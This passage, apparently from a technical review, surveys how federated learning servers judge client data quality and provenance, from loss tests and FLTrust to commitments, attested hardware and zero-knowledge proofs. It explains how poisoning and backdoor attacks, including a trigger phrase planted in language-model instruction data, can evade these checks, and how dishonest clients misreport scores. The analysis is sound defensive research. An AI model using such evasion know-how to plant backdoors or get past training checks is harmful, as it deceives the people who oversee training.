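*Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Tsai, Yen and Chen, 2026) uses a simpler score. The server measures the accuracy of each client's model on the server's own test data and rescales the results so that the worst client gets 0 and the best gets 1. Among 100 simulated clients, the score fell as the share of wrong labels rose. It also tended to be lower for clients whose data covered fewer classes, even though all their labels were correct.

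Excluding clients that held only a few classes lowered the model's accuracy when they made up 10% of clients, but excluding clients with systematically wrong labels raised it when they made up 80%. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that their score cannot distinguish between these two kinds of client. When scores vary widely, their selection rule prioritizes quality over fairness because they consider wrong labels more harmful.

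The rescaling makes this rule unreliable. If every client's accuracy is between 90% and 91%, the worst client still gets a score of 0 and the best gets 1, even though they hardly differ.

### When the reference data omits a minority

The server's operator needs a source of reference data. A hospital consortium, for example, might pay radiologists to label a hundred scans or use a public collection. If the operator took the data from clients without checking it, an attacker could influence the standard used to judge every client.

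A small or convenient collection may contain few unusual patients. Suppose an update from the hospital with unusual patients lowers the model's loss on their scans from 2.30 to 0.69. For a healthy scan, this means that the estimated probability of bleeding falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The update also raises the loss on ordinary scans slightly, from 0.30 to 0.35. The verdict then depends on the make-up of the reference data:

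| Unusual patients in the reference data | Loss before | Loss after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.300 | 0.350 | reject |
| 2% | 0.340 | 0.357 | reject |
| 5% | 0.400 | 0.367 | accept |
| 10% | 0.500 | 0.384 | accept |

The server would accept the update only if more than about 3% of its reference scans came from unusual patients. With 100 reference scans, it would reject the update if three came from such patients and accept it if four did. If none did, improvements for these patients could never count in the hospital's favour.

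*VARS-FL* tested how much the composition of the reference data matters in its own system, which learns to recognise 15 classes of network traffic. The server first used 110,407 reference examples with the same mix of classes as the clients' combined data, then 2,250 examples, with 150 from each class. Accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.6%. The paper reports that every measure changed by less than one percentage point, but its table shows precision falling from 80.3% to 73.9%.

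*VARS-FL* argues that accuracy stays stable because the server compares two losses on the same data, which largely cancels out any imbalance. The brain-scan example shows that this does not always happen. Both reference sets also contained every class, so the experiment could not show what happens when a class is missing. The paper acknowledges that the server may then undervalue clients that hold the missing class.

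### From test results to client selection

*VARS-FL* uses the results to select clients for later rounds. Suppose the shared model has a loss of 0.50 on the reference data, and three clients' models have losses of 0.46, 0.48 and 0.55. The improvements are 0.04, 0.02 and 0, because the method counts any deterioration as zero. The server divides each improvement by the largest, so the clients score about 1, about 0.5 and a small minimum value. The best client scores close to 1 even in a round where no client helps much, and a slightly harmful update scores the same as a very harmful one.

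The reputation formula described earlier averages the last five of these scores for each client and rewards frequent participation. In the experiments, the server selected ten of 100 simulated devices in each of 100 rounds. It chose all ten at random for roughly the first 15 rounds, then chose the seven with the best reputations and three others at random.

The new method's accuracy averaged 81.9% over three runs, compared with 76.7% for purely random selection. Power-of-Choice and Oort, two methods that favour clients with a high loss on their own data, averaged 79.3% and 68.7%. The new method passed 80% accuracy after about 60 rounds in every run, while random selection did so in only one run, after 99 rounds.

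The gains were uneven. In one run, the share of port scans that the model recognised rose from 41% to 93%, but the share of "Backdoor" traffic (a type of malicious traffic, unrelated to poisoning) fell from 90% with random selection to 79%. *VARS-FL* attributes this fall to clients whose data the model already handled well. Their updates brought little improvement at the time, so their reputations fell even though their data was correct and relevant.

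The method assumes honest clients and would offer limited protection against dishonest ones. Scores affect only future selection, so an update that raises the loss still enters the average with its full weight. A client that failed every test would take part about four times in 100 rounds, compared with ten times under random selection.

### Comparing updates with the server's own

The server can also train on the reference data and check whether each client's update points in a similar direction to its own, instead of testing each model. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) proposed this defence for cases where most clients may be malicious and the server therefore can't rely on the majority.

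Write $g_0$ for the server's own update, $g_i$ for client $i$'s update and $\|g\|$ for the length of an update. The trust score is the cosine similarity between the two updates, with negative values set to zero:

$$T_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right)$$

The server then rescales every client's update to the length of its own and takes an average weighted by trust:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

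Rescaling stops a client from gaining influence by sending an oversized update. The weights also don't depend on how many examples a client claims to have, so exaggerating that number doesn't affect them.

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is (2, 0), which has length 2:

| Client | Update | Length | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hospital A | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.8 | (1.6, 1.2) |
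| Ordinary hospital B | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.0 | (2, 0) |
| Unusual patients | (−3, 4) | 5 | 0 | (−1.2, 1.6) |
| Falsified labels | (−8, −6) | 10 | 0 | (−1.6, −1.2) |

A plain average of the four updates is (−1.5, 0.25), which moves the first parameter in the wrong direction. FLTrust gives about (1.82, 0.53). It removes the falsified update, but also the one from the hospital with unusual patients.

If the reference data included some of those patients, the server's own update might be (1.2, 1.6) instead. The hospital with unusual patients would then get a trust score of 0.28, and the hospital with falsified labels would still get 0. Better reference data can therefore distinguish the two hospitals, while comparing clients with the majority may never do so.

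Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on five image datasets and one dataset of movements recorded by smartphones, using fewer than 100 reference examples. On a version of MNIST, its error rate stayed at 4% even when 60% of clients colluded in an attack designed against it, the same rate as plain averaging with no attack. An attack designed against Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%. FLTrust worked well as long as the reference data did not differ too much from the clients' data as a whole, which is hard for a server to check when it cannot see the clients' data.

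### Shapley values

A client's usefulness also depends on who else takes part. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, accounts for this by averaging what a client adds to every possible group of the others. If $S$ is the set of $m$ clients in a round and $v(T)$ is the accuracy on reference data of a model built from the updates of group $T$, then client $i$'s value is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{T \subseteq S \setminus \{i\}} \binom{m-1}{|T|}^{-1}\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

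The binomial term makes every group size count equally, although there are more groups of some sizes than of others.

Suppose the current model is 50% accurate. Hospitals A and B have similar data, and either one's update alone raises accuracy to 60%, while the two together reach 62%. Hospital C has unusual patients. Its update alone gives only 54%, but C together with either A or B reaches 68%, and all three reach 70%. The gains, in percentage points, are:

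| Hospital | Joins first | Joins second, on average | Joins last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 6.7 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 2 | 6.7 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6.7 |

C would rank last if we tested each update alone, but first if we measured what the group loses without each hospital. The Shapley values are equal, and they add up to the full gain of 20 points, which makes them a natural basis for dividing a payment.

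They still reflect the gaps in the reference data. If that data contained none of C's patients, C's gains would shrink or turn negative in every column. Each additional client also doubles the number of groups the server has to test, from 16 for four clients to 1,024 for ten.

### Paying for quality

*Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection* (Fei, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) presents SBRO-FL, a system for organisations that expect payment, which combines Shapley values with reputation and prices. Each client names its price before training. In every round, the server selects the group of clients with the highest total reputation score that it can afford. For this choice, it halves a client's score once for each of the previous five rounds in which it selected that client, which gives other clients a chance to show what they can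 contribute.

After the round, the server calculates Shapley values. A client with a value of zero or below loses reputation, and the loss grows with each recent failure. A client with a positive value gains in proportion to

$$1 - e^{-c/b}$$

where $c$ is its share of all positive contributions and $b$ is its share of the prices of the clients that made them. A client that contributes half the value for a quarter of the price gets 0.86. One that contributes a quarter for half the price gets 0.39.

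Before selecting clients, the server converts each client's reputation into a score that should treat a below-average reputation as a serious risk. But the printed formula gives clients below the average a positive score that increases with their distance from it, so the worst client would outrank one just below the average. The formula is probably missing a minus sign, since the system could hardly have performed as it did without one.

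The main experiment had 40 clients with 250 images each. Only eight had correct labels, and the rest had wrong labels on 60–90% of their images. Prices averaged 10 and the budget was 45, enough for about four clients per round. In a second experiment, the clients with the worst labels asked for only 6 and those with correct labels asked for 14, so the same budget bought seven of the worst clients or three of the best. Average accuracy on four image datasets was:

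| Selection method | Similar prices | Bad data offered cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| SBRO-FL | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Random, within the budget | 69.2% | 65.3% |
| All clients, no budget | 65.4% | 65.1% |
| Random, from clients with correct labels only | 78.2% | 78.1% |

SBRO-FL came within about two points of a server that was told in advance which clients had correct labels, and low prices did not lead it to favor clients with wrong labels. However, Fei and colleagues divided the images among clients at random, so no honest client had unusual data. This made a negative Shapley value a fairly clear sign of wrong labels, which it would not be in a group of dissimilar hospitals. They also did not test SBRO-FL's components separately. A simple loss test might also have found the clients with correct labels, since they were so much better than the others.

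### Clients that exclude themselves

A client can inspect its own examples directly, which the server cannot do. *Empowering Clients*, by Talukder, Rana and colleagues, presents FedSRC, a system in which each client measures the shared model's loss on its own data before training. If the loss is above a limit, the client skips the round. The server sets the limit at the median of the training losses that clients reported in the previous round, plus a multiple of their spread.

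The system then adjusts the limit for clients with a skewed mix of classes:

$$\text{client's limit} = \text{server's limit} \times (1 - \beta \times \text{skew})$$

Lowering the limit makes it harder for unusual clients to take part, because they must stay below it, although Talukder and colleagues describe the change as making it easier. With $\beta = 0.45$ and a skew of 0.5, a limit of 1.0 becomes about 0.78. A lower limit would make sense for clients that hold only a few easy classes, because they can have a low loss even when their data is noisy. But it would make it even harder for a hospital whose patients are both unusual and difficult to diagnose to take part.

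On FEMNIST, with faulty data at 30% of clients, the system reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for plain averaging. At the best setting, about 37% of clients sat out. Even if these included every faulty client, at least one in ten good clients also sat out.

Talukder and colleagues also tracked losses over time and found a difference that could help with the two hospitals. Clients with very rare data and clients with bad data started with similar losses, but the bad clients' losses later became clearly different from the others. A model can learn from rare but correct examples much better than from random labels. This only works if the clients with rare data take part, because a model that never trains on their data is unlikely to improve on it. FedSRC therefore lets excluded clients rejoin occasionally, for example in 10% of rounds.

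### Filtering data for language models

Clients can also filter individual examples. This is useful for instruction tuning, which trains a language model on pairs of instructions and responses, because one client may hold good and bad pairs side by side. Du, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FedDQC*, score each pair by how much the instruction helps the model predict the response. For an instruction $q$ and a response $a$, the instruction-response alignment is

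$$\text{IRA}(q, a) = L(a) - L(a \mid q)$$

where $L(a)$ is the model's loss on the response alone and $L(a \mid q)$ is its loss when it also has the instruction. If the loss falls from 40 to 25, the score is 15. If someone has swapped in the response to a different question, the instruction hardly helps and the score is close to zero. The printed formula adds up the loss over all the words in the response, so it favours long responses unless the software corrects for length.

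Each client discards pairs that score below a common threshold and sorts the rest by score. It trains on the highest-scoring pairs first, then on lower-scoring ones, and recalculates the scores with the improved model before each stage.

Du and colleagues trained the 2023 language model Llama 2 on datasets in which they had damaged half the pairs. On questions about medical research, accuracy was 68.1% without filtering, 75.1% with the full method and 75.0% with undamaged data. Filtering without the special order gave 72.5%, so the order accounted for more than a third of the gain. On mathematics problems, the full method raised accuracy from 20.5% to 29.0%, compared with 29.9% for undamaged data. The method also helped with real conversations that nobody had deliberately damaged. Training on the best 70% gave a score of 4.78 on a test of conversational ability, compared with 4.48 for training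 on all of them.

The score measures how relevant a response is to its question, not whether it is correct. If the question is which drug treats a disease and the response names the wrong drug, the question still makes the response much easier to predict. The damaged pairs in these experiments mainly had missing, garbled or mismatched text, which is easier to detect with this score than a plausible error.

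Clients also need a common standard, or a careless client might keep data that a careful one would discard. In *Enhancing Data Quality in Federated Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024), the server chooses ten good examples and uses their average score as the threshold for every client. With 20 clients and medical questions, filtering by a score similar to IRA raised average accuracy on multiple-choice tests from 34.8% to 44.3%, slightly above the 44.0% from training only on good data.

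The choice of score mattered a great deal. Perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is, reached only 36.2%. It also did worse than no filtering on both measures of answer quality, although Zhao and colleagues write that their methods consistently beat training on low-quality data. A fluent response to the wrong question can still score well on perplexity because its text is predictable. The threshold is also strict. It is the average score of ten good examples, so roughly half of all equally good data would probably fall below it. Ten examples are also too few to represent many specialities, so a clinic for rare diseases might lose most of its data.

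### Completeness in hospital records

Hospitals often record different things, so a field that is always filled in at one may be blank at another. *Enhancing Federated Survival Analysis through Peer-Driven Client Reputation in Healthcare* (Seidi, Roy and Das, 2025) uses completeness to group hospitals instead of rejecting them. Each hospital calculates the share of its patients with a value in each field. A hospital that records age for everyone, tumour size for 60% and a genetic test for nobody would report (1, 0.6, 0). Hospitals with similar lists and similar predicted risks then train a model together to predict how long patients will survive.

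Within each group, the hospitals rate one another. Each hospital tests a model on its own patients with and without another hospital's update, and reports the difference in the concordance index. The concordance index is the probability that, of two patients whose survival can be compared, the one with the higher predicted risk dies first, and random predictions score 0.5 on average. A hospital's reputation rises or falls with these reports, and reports from hospitals with good reputations count more.

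Seidi and colleagues tested the system on breast cancer records from ten US states, treating each state as a client. The average concordance index was 0.743 with reputation and 0.730 without it. The system did better with reputation in all ten states, but the gains were small. In a simulation where some clients behaved honestly at first and then gradually added noise, their reputations fell quickly if the noise was strong and slowly if it was weak.

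Complete records can still be wrong, so a hospital with falsified labels would report a perfect list. The ratings by other hospitals might catch the falsification. But they could also penalise a hospital that has unusual patients but records the same fields as its neighbours, because the neighbours test its update on their own patients.

### Clients that misreport

Checks that run on the client work well against honest mistakes. A hospital with a failing scanner has good reason to want to know, and may willingly stop participating until the scanner is repaired. But an attacker can skip the filter, report a false score or falsely claim that its records are complete, and the server cannot detect this unless the client can prove that the filter ran. Tsai and colleagues chose to test models on the server partly because clients might manipulate their own reports to get selected.

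Talukder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They assume that an attacker may tamper with a client's sensors but not its training software, and they note that malicious clients may not exclude themselves. False reports can also weaken the check on other clients. Suppose nine clients report training losses of 1 and a tenth reports 100. The median stays at 1, but the spread in the printed formula rises to about 31. With the suggested multiplier of 1.5, the cutoff becomes about 48, so almost any client would pass.

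The hospital ratings have a different weakness, because a malicious hospital could earn good ratings with an honest update and send the server a poisoned one. To protect privacy, each hospital sends other hospitals a copy of its update with random noise added, and sends the original to the server. The procedure that Seidi and colleagues describe does not check that the copy matches the original.

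### Attacks that leave ordinary accuracy intact

A backdoor that makes the model label green cars as birds may not raise the loss on the reference data if that data contains no green cars. An attacker who also trains on plenty of correct examples may even lower the loss, and so get a good score in VARS-FL and a positive Shapley value in SBRO-FL. The server's operator could add green cars to the reference data, but only if they already suspected this backdoor.

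Checks on the client's own data do no better. Completeness lists stay the same when someone changes a few labels. Instruction-response alignment scores might even rise for backdoor examples when the client recalculates them, because the instruction makes the planted response easier to predict once the language model starts to associate the attacker's trigger phrase with that response.

FLTrust offers some protection against backdoor attacks, because many of them rely on oversized updates to still have an effect after averaging, and rescaling removes that advantage. Cao and colleagues report that the method withstood one such attack. But a backdoor can also be a modest addition to an otherwise honest update. In the two-parameter example, hospital A sent (4, 3) and the server's own update was (2, 0). The server has no information about the second parameter, so A gets a trust score of 0.8 whether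 the 3 comes from its patients or from a backdoor.

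## Proving where training data came from

Unlike quality checks, which measure how data affects a model, data provenance concerns the data's history. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes provenance as a record attached to each data point, which might list the device that collected it, the device's firmware version, the user account and the time.

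Suppose a genuine hospital scanner takes a brain scan that shows bleeding and adds a digital signature to the image. Someone at the hospital then enters the diagnosis "healthy". The image has sound provenance, because the signature ties it to the scanner. It also has integrity, because nobody has changed it since. It is still a bad training example, because its label is false. Provenance, integrity and quality can each fail separately:

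| Training example | Provenance | Integrity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scan with a false diagnosis | known | intact | wrong label |
| Signed scan with a correct diagnosis, cropped later without a record | known up to the cropping | broken | possibly still good |
| Correctly labelled scan from an anonymous website | unknown | intact since download | good |

The label's provenance is separate from the image's, because the scanner produced the image and a person typed the diagnosis. A record of who typed the diagnosis would help an investigator trace an error, but it would not guarantee that the diagnosis is correct.

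### Written records and audits

The weakest evidence is a written description. A datasheet describes a dataset's contents and purpose, and a model card does the same for a trained model. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) point out in *VerifiableFL* that companies publish such descriptions without proof. For example, OpenAI's model card for GPT-5 describes filtering that reduces personal information in the training data, but outsiders who can only query the model cannot verify this. In federated learning, the reader has to trust every client's description as well as the server's.

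A hospital's signed datasheet proves only that the hospital made the statement. An auditor who visits can learn more by comparing a sample of diagnoses with the original reports, or by asking a second radiologist to read the scans. This is the most direct way to discover that the scan with the false diagnosis shows bleeding. But the auditor sees only a sample and has to trust that the hospital trained on the files it presented.

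Written records will soon matter more in Europe because the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the origin and quality of training data in high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the high-risk requirements take effect, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices.

### Data signed at the source

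A signature from the scanner provides evidence of where a scan came from, so others don't have to rely on the hospital's word. The scanner holds a secret key. When it takes a scan, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with its key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

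The person checking has to trust that the key is still secret and that it belongs to a genuine scanner. Even then, the scanner will sign whatever it records, including a scan of the wrong patient or a test object. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues warn in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* that attackers can tamper with a sensor's measurements. The false reading would then get a valid signature. Signatures also don't show that a dataset is complete. A hospital could leave out every scan showing bleeding, and the remaining signatures would still be valid.

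An institution can sign data too. *Props for Machine-Learning Security* (2024) gives the example of a patient, Alice, who wants to contribute her health record to a company's diagnostic model. She retrieves the record from her hospital's web portal and proves to the company that it came from there, without revealing its contents. The proof covers the diagnosis as well as the image. It stops Alice from inventing a record, but it would also authenticate a false diagnosis entered by the hospital.

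*Sentry* (2025) checks signed datasets while a model trains on them. Each provider signs one hash-like total of its examples' fingerprints, and each example carries its provider's name. As examples reach the graphics processor in random order, the system adds up their fingerprints separately for each provider. Order doesn't affect the totals, so comparing them with the signed ones exposes missing or altered examples.

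All these checks assume that whoever verifies the signature can see the data or a proof about it. A federated server never receives the scan, so it cannot check the scanner's signature. The hospital can check it, but the server would then have to trust the hospital to report the result truthfully.

### Tracing bad data to its source

Provenance cannot reveal a false diagnosis by itself, but it can show which examples have a common origin. If one employee has falsified many diagnoses, grouping the scans by who entered the diagnosis puts the bad examples together, where their combined effect is easier to detect. Baracaldo and colleagues proposed this in 2017 and believed they were the first to use provenance to filter out poisoned data. They assumed that nobody could forge the provenance records and that an attacker controlled only some of the sources. The method has four steps:

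1. Group the untrusted examples by a feature of their provenance, such as the device or user account.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted examples and another without one of the groups.
3. Compare the two models on a small set of trusted examples.
4. Discard the group if the model trained without it does better, then repeat the comparison for the next group.

In a simulation with ten honest devices and two compromised ones, 200 of the 1,000 training examples were poisoned. Without a defence, this lowered accuracy by about 20%. The method needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence, and with 280 it performed nearly as well as a model trained only on good data.

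The results were less consistent when the number of compromised devices varied. With 50 examples per device and 30% of devices compromised, the method raised accuracy from 50% (no better than guessing between the two classes) to 73%. With 10% compromised, the method lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%, presumably because it discarded good groups. The simulation also suited the method, because each device sent either only good examples or only poisoned ones. If the operator grouped examples by scanner, an employee who falsified diagnoses for scans from every machine would spread bad examples across all the groups.

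A second version of the method works without trusted examples. It splits each group into a training half and an evaluation half. When it tests a group, it removes both halves so that a source cannot influence its own evaluation. In a small example from Baracaldo and colleagues, removing poisoned data only from the training set lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the false labels in the evaluation set now counted as errors. Removing it from both sets raised the accuracy to 93%. They left a fuller test of this version to future work.

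A federated server cannot use either version as described, because it would need the individual examples and their provenance records to retrain the model. It can treat each client as one group and leave out that client's update, as some quality checks do. But this cannot separate one employee's diagnoses from the rest of the hospital's data, and secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. A hospital that suspects a problem could run the method on its own data. If the hospital is dishonest, the server needs evidence that doesn't depend on the hospital's cooperation.

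### Committing to a dataset before training

A cryptographic commitment fixes the contents of a hospital's dataset before training. The hospital gives the server a short code that reveals nothing about the data. If the hospital later changes a single diagnosis, the code no longer matches the dataset.

A common way to build the code is a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. For four scans $x_1, \dots, x_4$ with diagnoses $y_1, \dots, y_4$ and a hash function $H$,

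$$h_i = H(x_i, y_i), \qquad \text{root} = H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\, H(h_3, h_4)\big)$$

The hospital registers the root, usually after mixing in a random number so that nobody can test guesses about the data. To prove later that the third scan was in the dataset, it shows the auditor the scan, its diagnosis, $h_4$ and $H(h_1, h_2)$. The auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the registered one. With a million scans, the hospital would need to supply only about 20 hashes.

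This proves that the revealed scan and diagnosis were in the dataset when the hospital registered it. The auditor must trust the hash function and the record of the registration time. In the example, the hospital can't replace the false diagnosis with the correct one when an auditor arrives, so the commitment makes an inspection more useful.

However, the hospital could commit to invented scans as easily as real ones. George and colleagues state that a proof about committed data does not show that the data is genuine or representative. They suggest that clients register their commitments when they join, so that all later proofs refer to the same data. If each client adds its own random number, identical datasets will produce different codes, so comparing codes would not reveal that one party had registered the same dataset under several Sybil identities. A commitment also does not show that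 the client trained on the data.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) addresses this last problem for centralised training. The trainer keeps a cryptographic record that can only grow, and a verifier can query whether a particular example entered the training run. But the verifier needs access to the training data to detect every kind of cheating the method covers, including the omission of declared data, and federated learning rules out that access.

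### Hardware that attests which program ran

Special hardware can link the update to the committed dataset. The chip measures the program running on it and signs a statement about that program, called an attestation, so a client cannot secretly replace the training program. The attestation in Google's older keyboard system did not cover the app's training data.

Guo and colleagues record the data as well. Their system, VerifiableFL, works as follows:

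1. It divides each round into tasks, such as local training, adding privacy noise and averaging the updates. Each task runs in its own protected environment.
2. The client stores its dataset on a disk with a Merkle tree, and the system checks every block of data against the tree as it reads it.
3. After each task, the hardware signs a record with hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs. The record for local training covers the shared model, the dataset commitment and the update.
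4. An auditor checks the signatures, compares the programs with an approved list, and links the records by matching each task's output to the next task's input.

If a client changes its dataset between rounds, the commitment in the next record changes. If the client alters its update after training, the hash no longer matches the input to the next task. The records therefore prove that an approved program computed the update from the committed dataset. They also cover the server, so an auditor can detect if the server left out a client's update.

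The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the approved programs, and assume that nobody has physically extracted the signing key. Many earlier systems also depended on keeping other keys secret in the computer's memory, where attackers have repeatedly read them. Guo and colleagues designed environments, called exclaves, that remain trustworthy even if an attacker can read everything inside them. Exclaves require a change to the chip's built-in software that the researchers could not make, so their prototype imitates the change with existing features and is slightly less secure.

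The prototype ran with four clients on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using public text and image datasets, and slowed training by less than 12%. The system is not designed to detect data poisoned before training starts, so a scan with a false diagnosis would pass through with a complete set of valid records.

The hardware can prove that the client ran a filter. In one experiment, a program removed abusive text from the training data, and the auditor could confirm that the client trained on the cleaned version. This fixes a weakness of the client-side quality checks described earlier, which a dishonest client could skip. A hospital consortium could require every member to run a program that compares diagnoses with the original reports, but the program would catch a false diagnosis only if the report was still correct.

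### Audits that clients run on their own data

*Fortifying Federated Learning Towards Trustworthiness via Auditable Data Valuation* (Kumar, Jha and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit that depends on such protection. Its method, FAVD, gives each client a summary of typical data across all clients. The client uses the current model to convert each of its images into a list of numbers, and discards the image if this list is farther than a set limit from the typical one. The client then sends the server a summary of its own data, with random noise added for privacy.

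Kumar and colleagues' method scores data but does not prove where it came from, even though it is called auditable. They assume that the audit and the training run inside protected hardware, so a malicious client can change its data but not the audit. They tested the method on five datasets, three of them medical, with simulated clients and attackers.

The successor, *TriGuard-FL* (2026), keeps this filter and adds a score for the client's whole dataset, based on how much it differs from the typical data. The server then corrects updates from clients with suspicious scores instead of rejecting them. In the experiments below, half of the data at each malicious client was poisoned. Half of the 100 clients were malicious on CIFAR-10, and five of 20 were malicious on HAM10000, a set of skin images. All clients held non-IID data:

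| Dataset and attack | FedAvg, no attack | FedAvg, attacked | *TriGuard-FL*, no attack | *TriGuard-FL*, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 91.3% | 70.3% | 94.7% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10, false labels | 91.3% | 71.6% | 94.7% | 86.3% |
| HAM10000, altered images | 86.9% | 62.0% | 93.9% | 74.6% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with altered images was still 83.4% when the number of simulated clients rose from 100 to 1,000. The filter found 91% of the poisoned examples on CIFAR-10, but it is unclear how many good examples it discarded. *TriGuard-FL* reports a "benign retention fidelity" of 0.78. The name suggests that the filter kept 78% of good examples, but the printed definition describes the share it wrongly discarded.

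The correction as printed can also remove the part of a suspicious update that agrees with the trusted clients. The server calculates a trusted direction from the updates of clients with good scores, then removes the part of the suspicious update that lies along this direction. This helps if the update points the opposite way. But if the trusted direction is (1, 0) and the update is (2, 1), the correction at full strength leaves only (0, 1). The software may avoid this by correcting only updates that point against the trusted direction.

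Neither filter is well suited to catching the scan with the false diagnosis. As defined, the distance depends only on the image, so an ordinary-looking scan gets the same distance whether its label is "bleeding" or "healthy". The improvement against false labels in the table may occur because training on them changes how a client's model represents images. A correctly diagnosed scan of an unusual patient might be far from the typical data and get discarded. In the printed procedure, the client also calculates its own score and sends it to the server, so a dishonest client could report a better score unless hardware or a proof prevents it.

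### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. It can remove the need to trust a chip, but the verifier still relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and, in some systems, on an honest initial setup.

In federated learning, the hospital would have to prove that it knows a dataset $D$ and a random number $r$ for which

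$$c = \text{Commit}(D, r) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta = \text{Train}(w, D, s) - w$$

Here $c$ is the registered commitment, $w$ the shared model, $\Delta$ the update and $s$ the order in which training uses the examples. The server learns that the update came from the committed data but not what the data is.

*ZKBoost* (2026), which applies such proofs to models made of decision trees, requires the proofs to have three properties. Completeness means that an honest trainer can always produce a valid proof. Soundness means that anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset that leads to the model. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments.

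*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes how a trainer can prove which data it used to train a neural network. The trainer first commits to the data. A public source of random numbers then determines the order of the examples, so the trainer cannot pick an order that favours a particular result. The trainer proves that it carried out the training steps correctly and publishes a commitment to the finished model. It can then answer an auditor's questions about the data or model with further proofs.

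A valid proof of this kind would stop a client from sending an invented update, or from training on different data than it registered. It wouldn't stop a hospital from registering the scan with the false diagnosis and training on it correctly. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the committed dataset is already authenticated, and notes that existing work on proofs of training does the same. The proof therefore covers only what happens after signatures and audits have done their checks. In principle, a hospital could also prove that every image in its committed dataset has a valid signature from an approved scanner. The server would then have evidence of each image's path from the scanner to the update, but no evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

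*ZKPROV* (2025) proves that a language model was trained on a specific authenticated dataset without revealing the dataset's contents. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses a cryptographic commitment that also covers a list of the data's sources, licences and processing steps.

### Proofs of less than training

Complete proofs are slow because training is long and every step depends on the one before. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) considers proving training substantially harder than proving a model's answer to one question. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a modest image model. At that rate, a client that takes 60 steps per round, as in the first example of federated training, would need about 15 hours for each round.

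Many newer systems therefore prove something easier. Liang and colleagues have the trainer commit to a finished language model before an auditor chooses test texts, then prove how well the model predicts them. Proving the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds. Committing first prevents the trainer from tailoring the model to the test, but the proof does not cover the training data. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) also uses the name "proof of training", but its clients prove only that their models reach a claimed accuracy on a public dataset, so a client could pass with a model trained on data from anywhere.

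In George and colleagues' method, the members of a federation choose which conditions to prove. For example, hospitals might agree that each client's model must have a loss below some limit on that client's committed data. The test is tied to registered data, so a hospital can't switch to easier scans. However, a model trained on false diagnoses may fit them well, so a hospital that has falsified its labels could still pass with a valid proof. The server also proves that it combined the recorded updates correctly, but proving that it recorded every update it received would require a separate public log.

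### Checking data against physical laws

For some kinds of data, a proof can also test whether the contents are plausible. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, apply this to water plants that train a shared detector for cyberattacks. The water level $L$ in a tank with base area $A$ depends on the flow in and out:

$$A\,\Delta L = (Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t$$

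If a tank's base is 2 square metres and 0.02 cubic metres more flows in than out each second, the level must rise by 5 centimetres in five seconds. An attacker who invents each sensor's readings separately will probably break this rule. Each plant commits to its training data and proves that a sample of the readings satisfies such rules, without revealing the readings.

The system derived its rules from normal operating data, and they rejected none of 25 honest datasets. On two of the three water systems, they also rejected every invented dataset that broke the relations between sensors. Real data with a false label is harder to catch. In this case, three of ten plants present real readings from a past attack as normal operation, so that the detector learns to ignore that attack. Nine rules caught 20 of the 35 attacks recorded at one test plant. Across five ways of combining updates, the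 check prevented 78% of the resulting loss in the detector's ability to recognise the targeted attacks (95% confidence interval 57–97%).

The guarantee assumes that each plant trains only on the data it committed to. A plant could pass the check with genuine data and then train on something else. Attested hardware or a full proof of training could prevent this. The approach is less useful to hospitals because no simple physical law connects a brain scan to its diagnosis.

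### Use outside the laboratory

Written records and attested hardware are already in everyday use. AI companies publish model cards, and Google's keyboard runs attested programs on data from millions of phones. But Google's newest system uses the hardware mainly to protect phone owners' data, not to prove to the operator that a person typed the text.

The more ambitious systems remain experiments. VerifiableFL ran on a commercial cloud, but Guo and colleagues controlled all four clients and divided public datasets among them. Nijsse and colleagues used readings from two physical test plants, one of which treats about five gallons of water per minute, and from a simulated city network. Their federated clients were different time periods from the same plant's records, so no separate operators took part. George and colleagues built proofs of concept, and Liang and colleagues timed the main parts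 of their proof separately. *TriGuard-FL* simulated its clients, including those representing hospitals, on graphics processors.

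## Checks on updates the server cannot read

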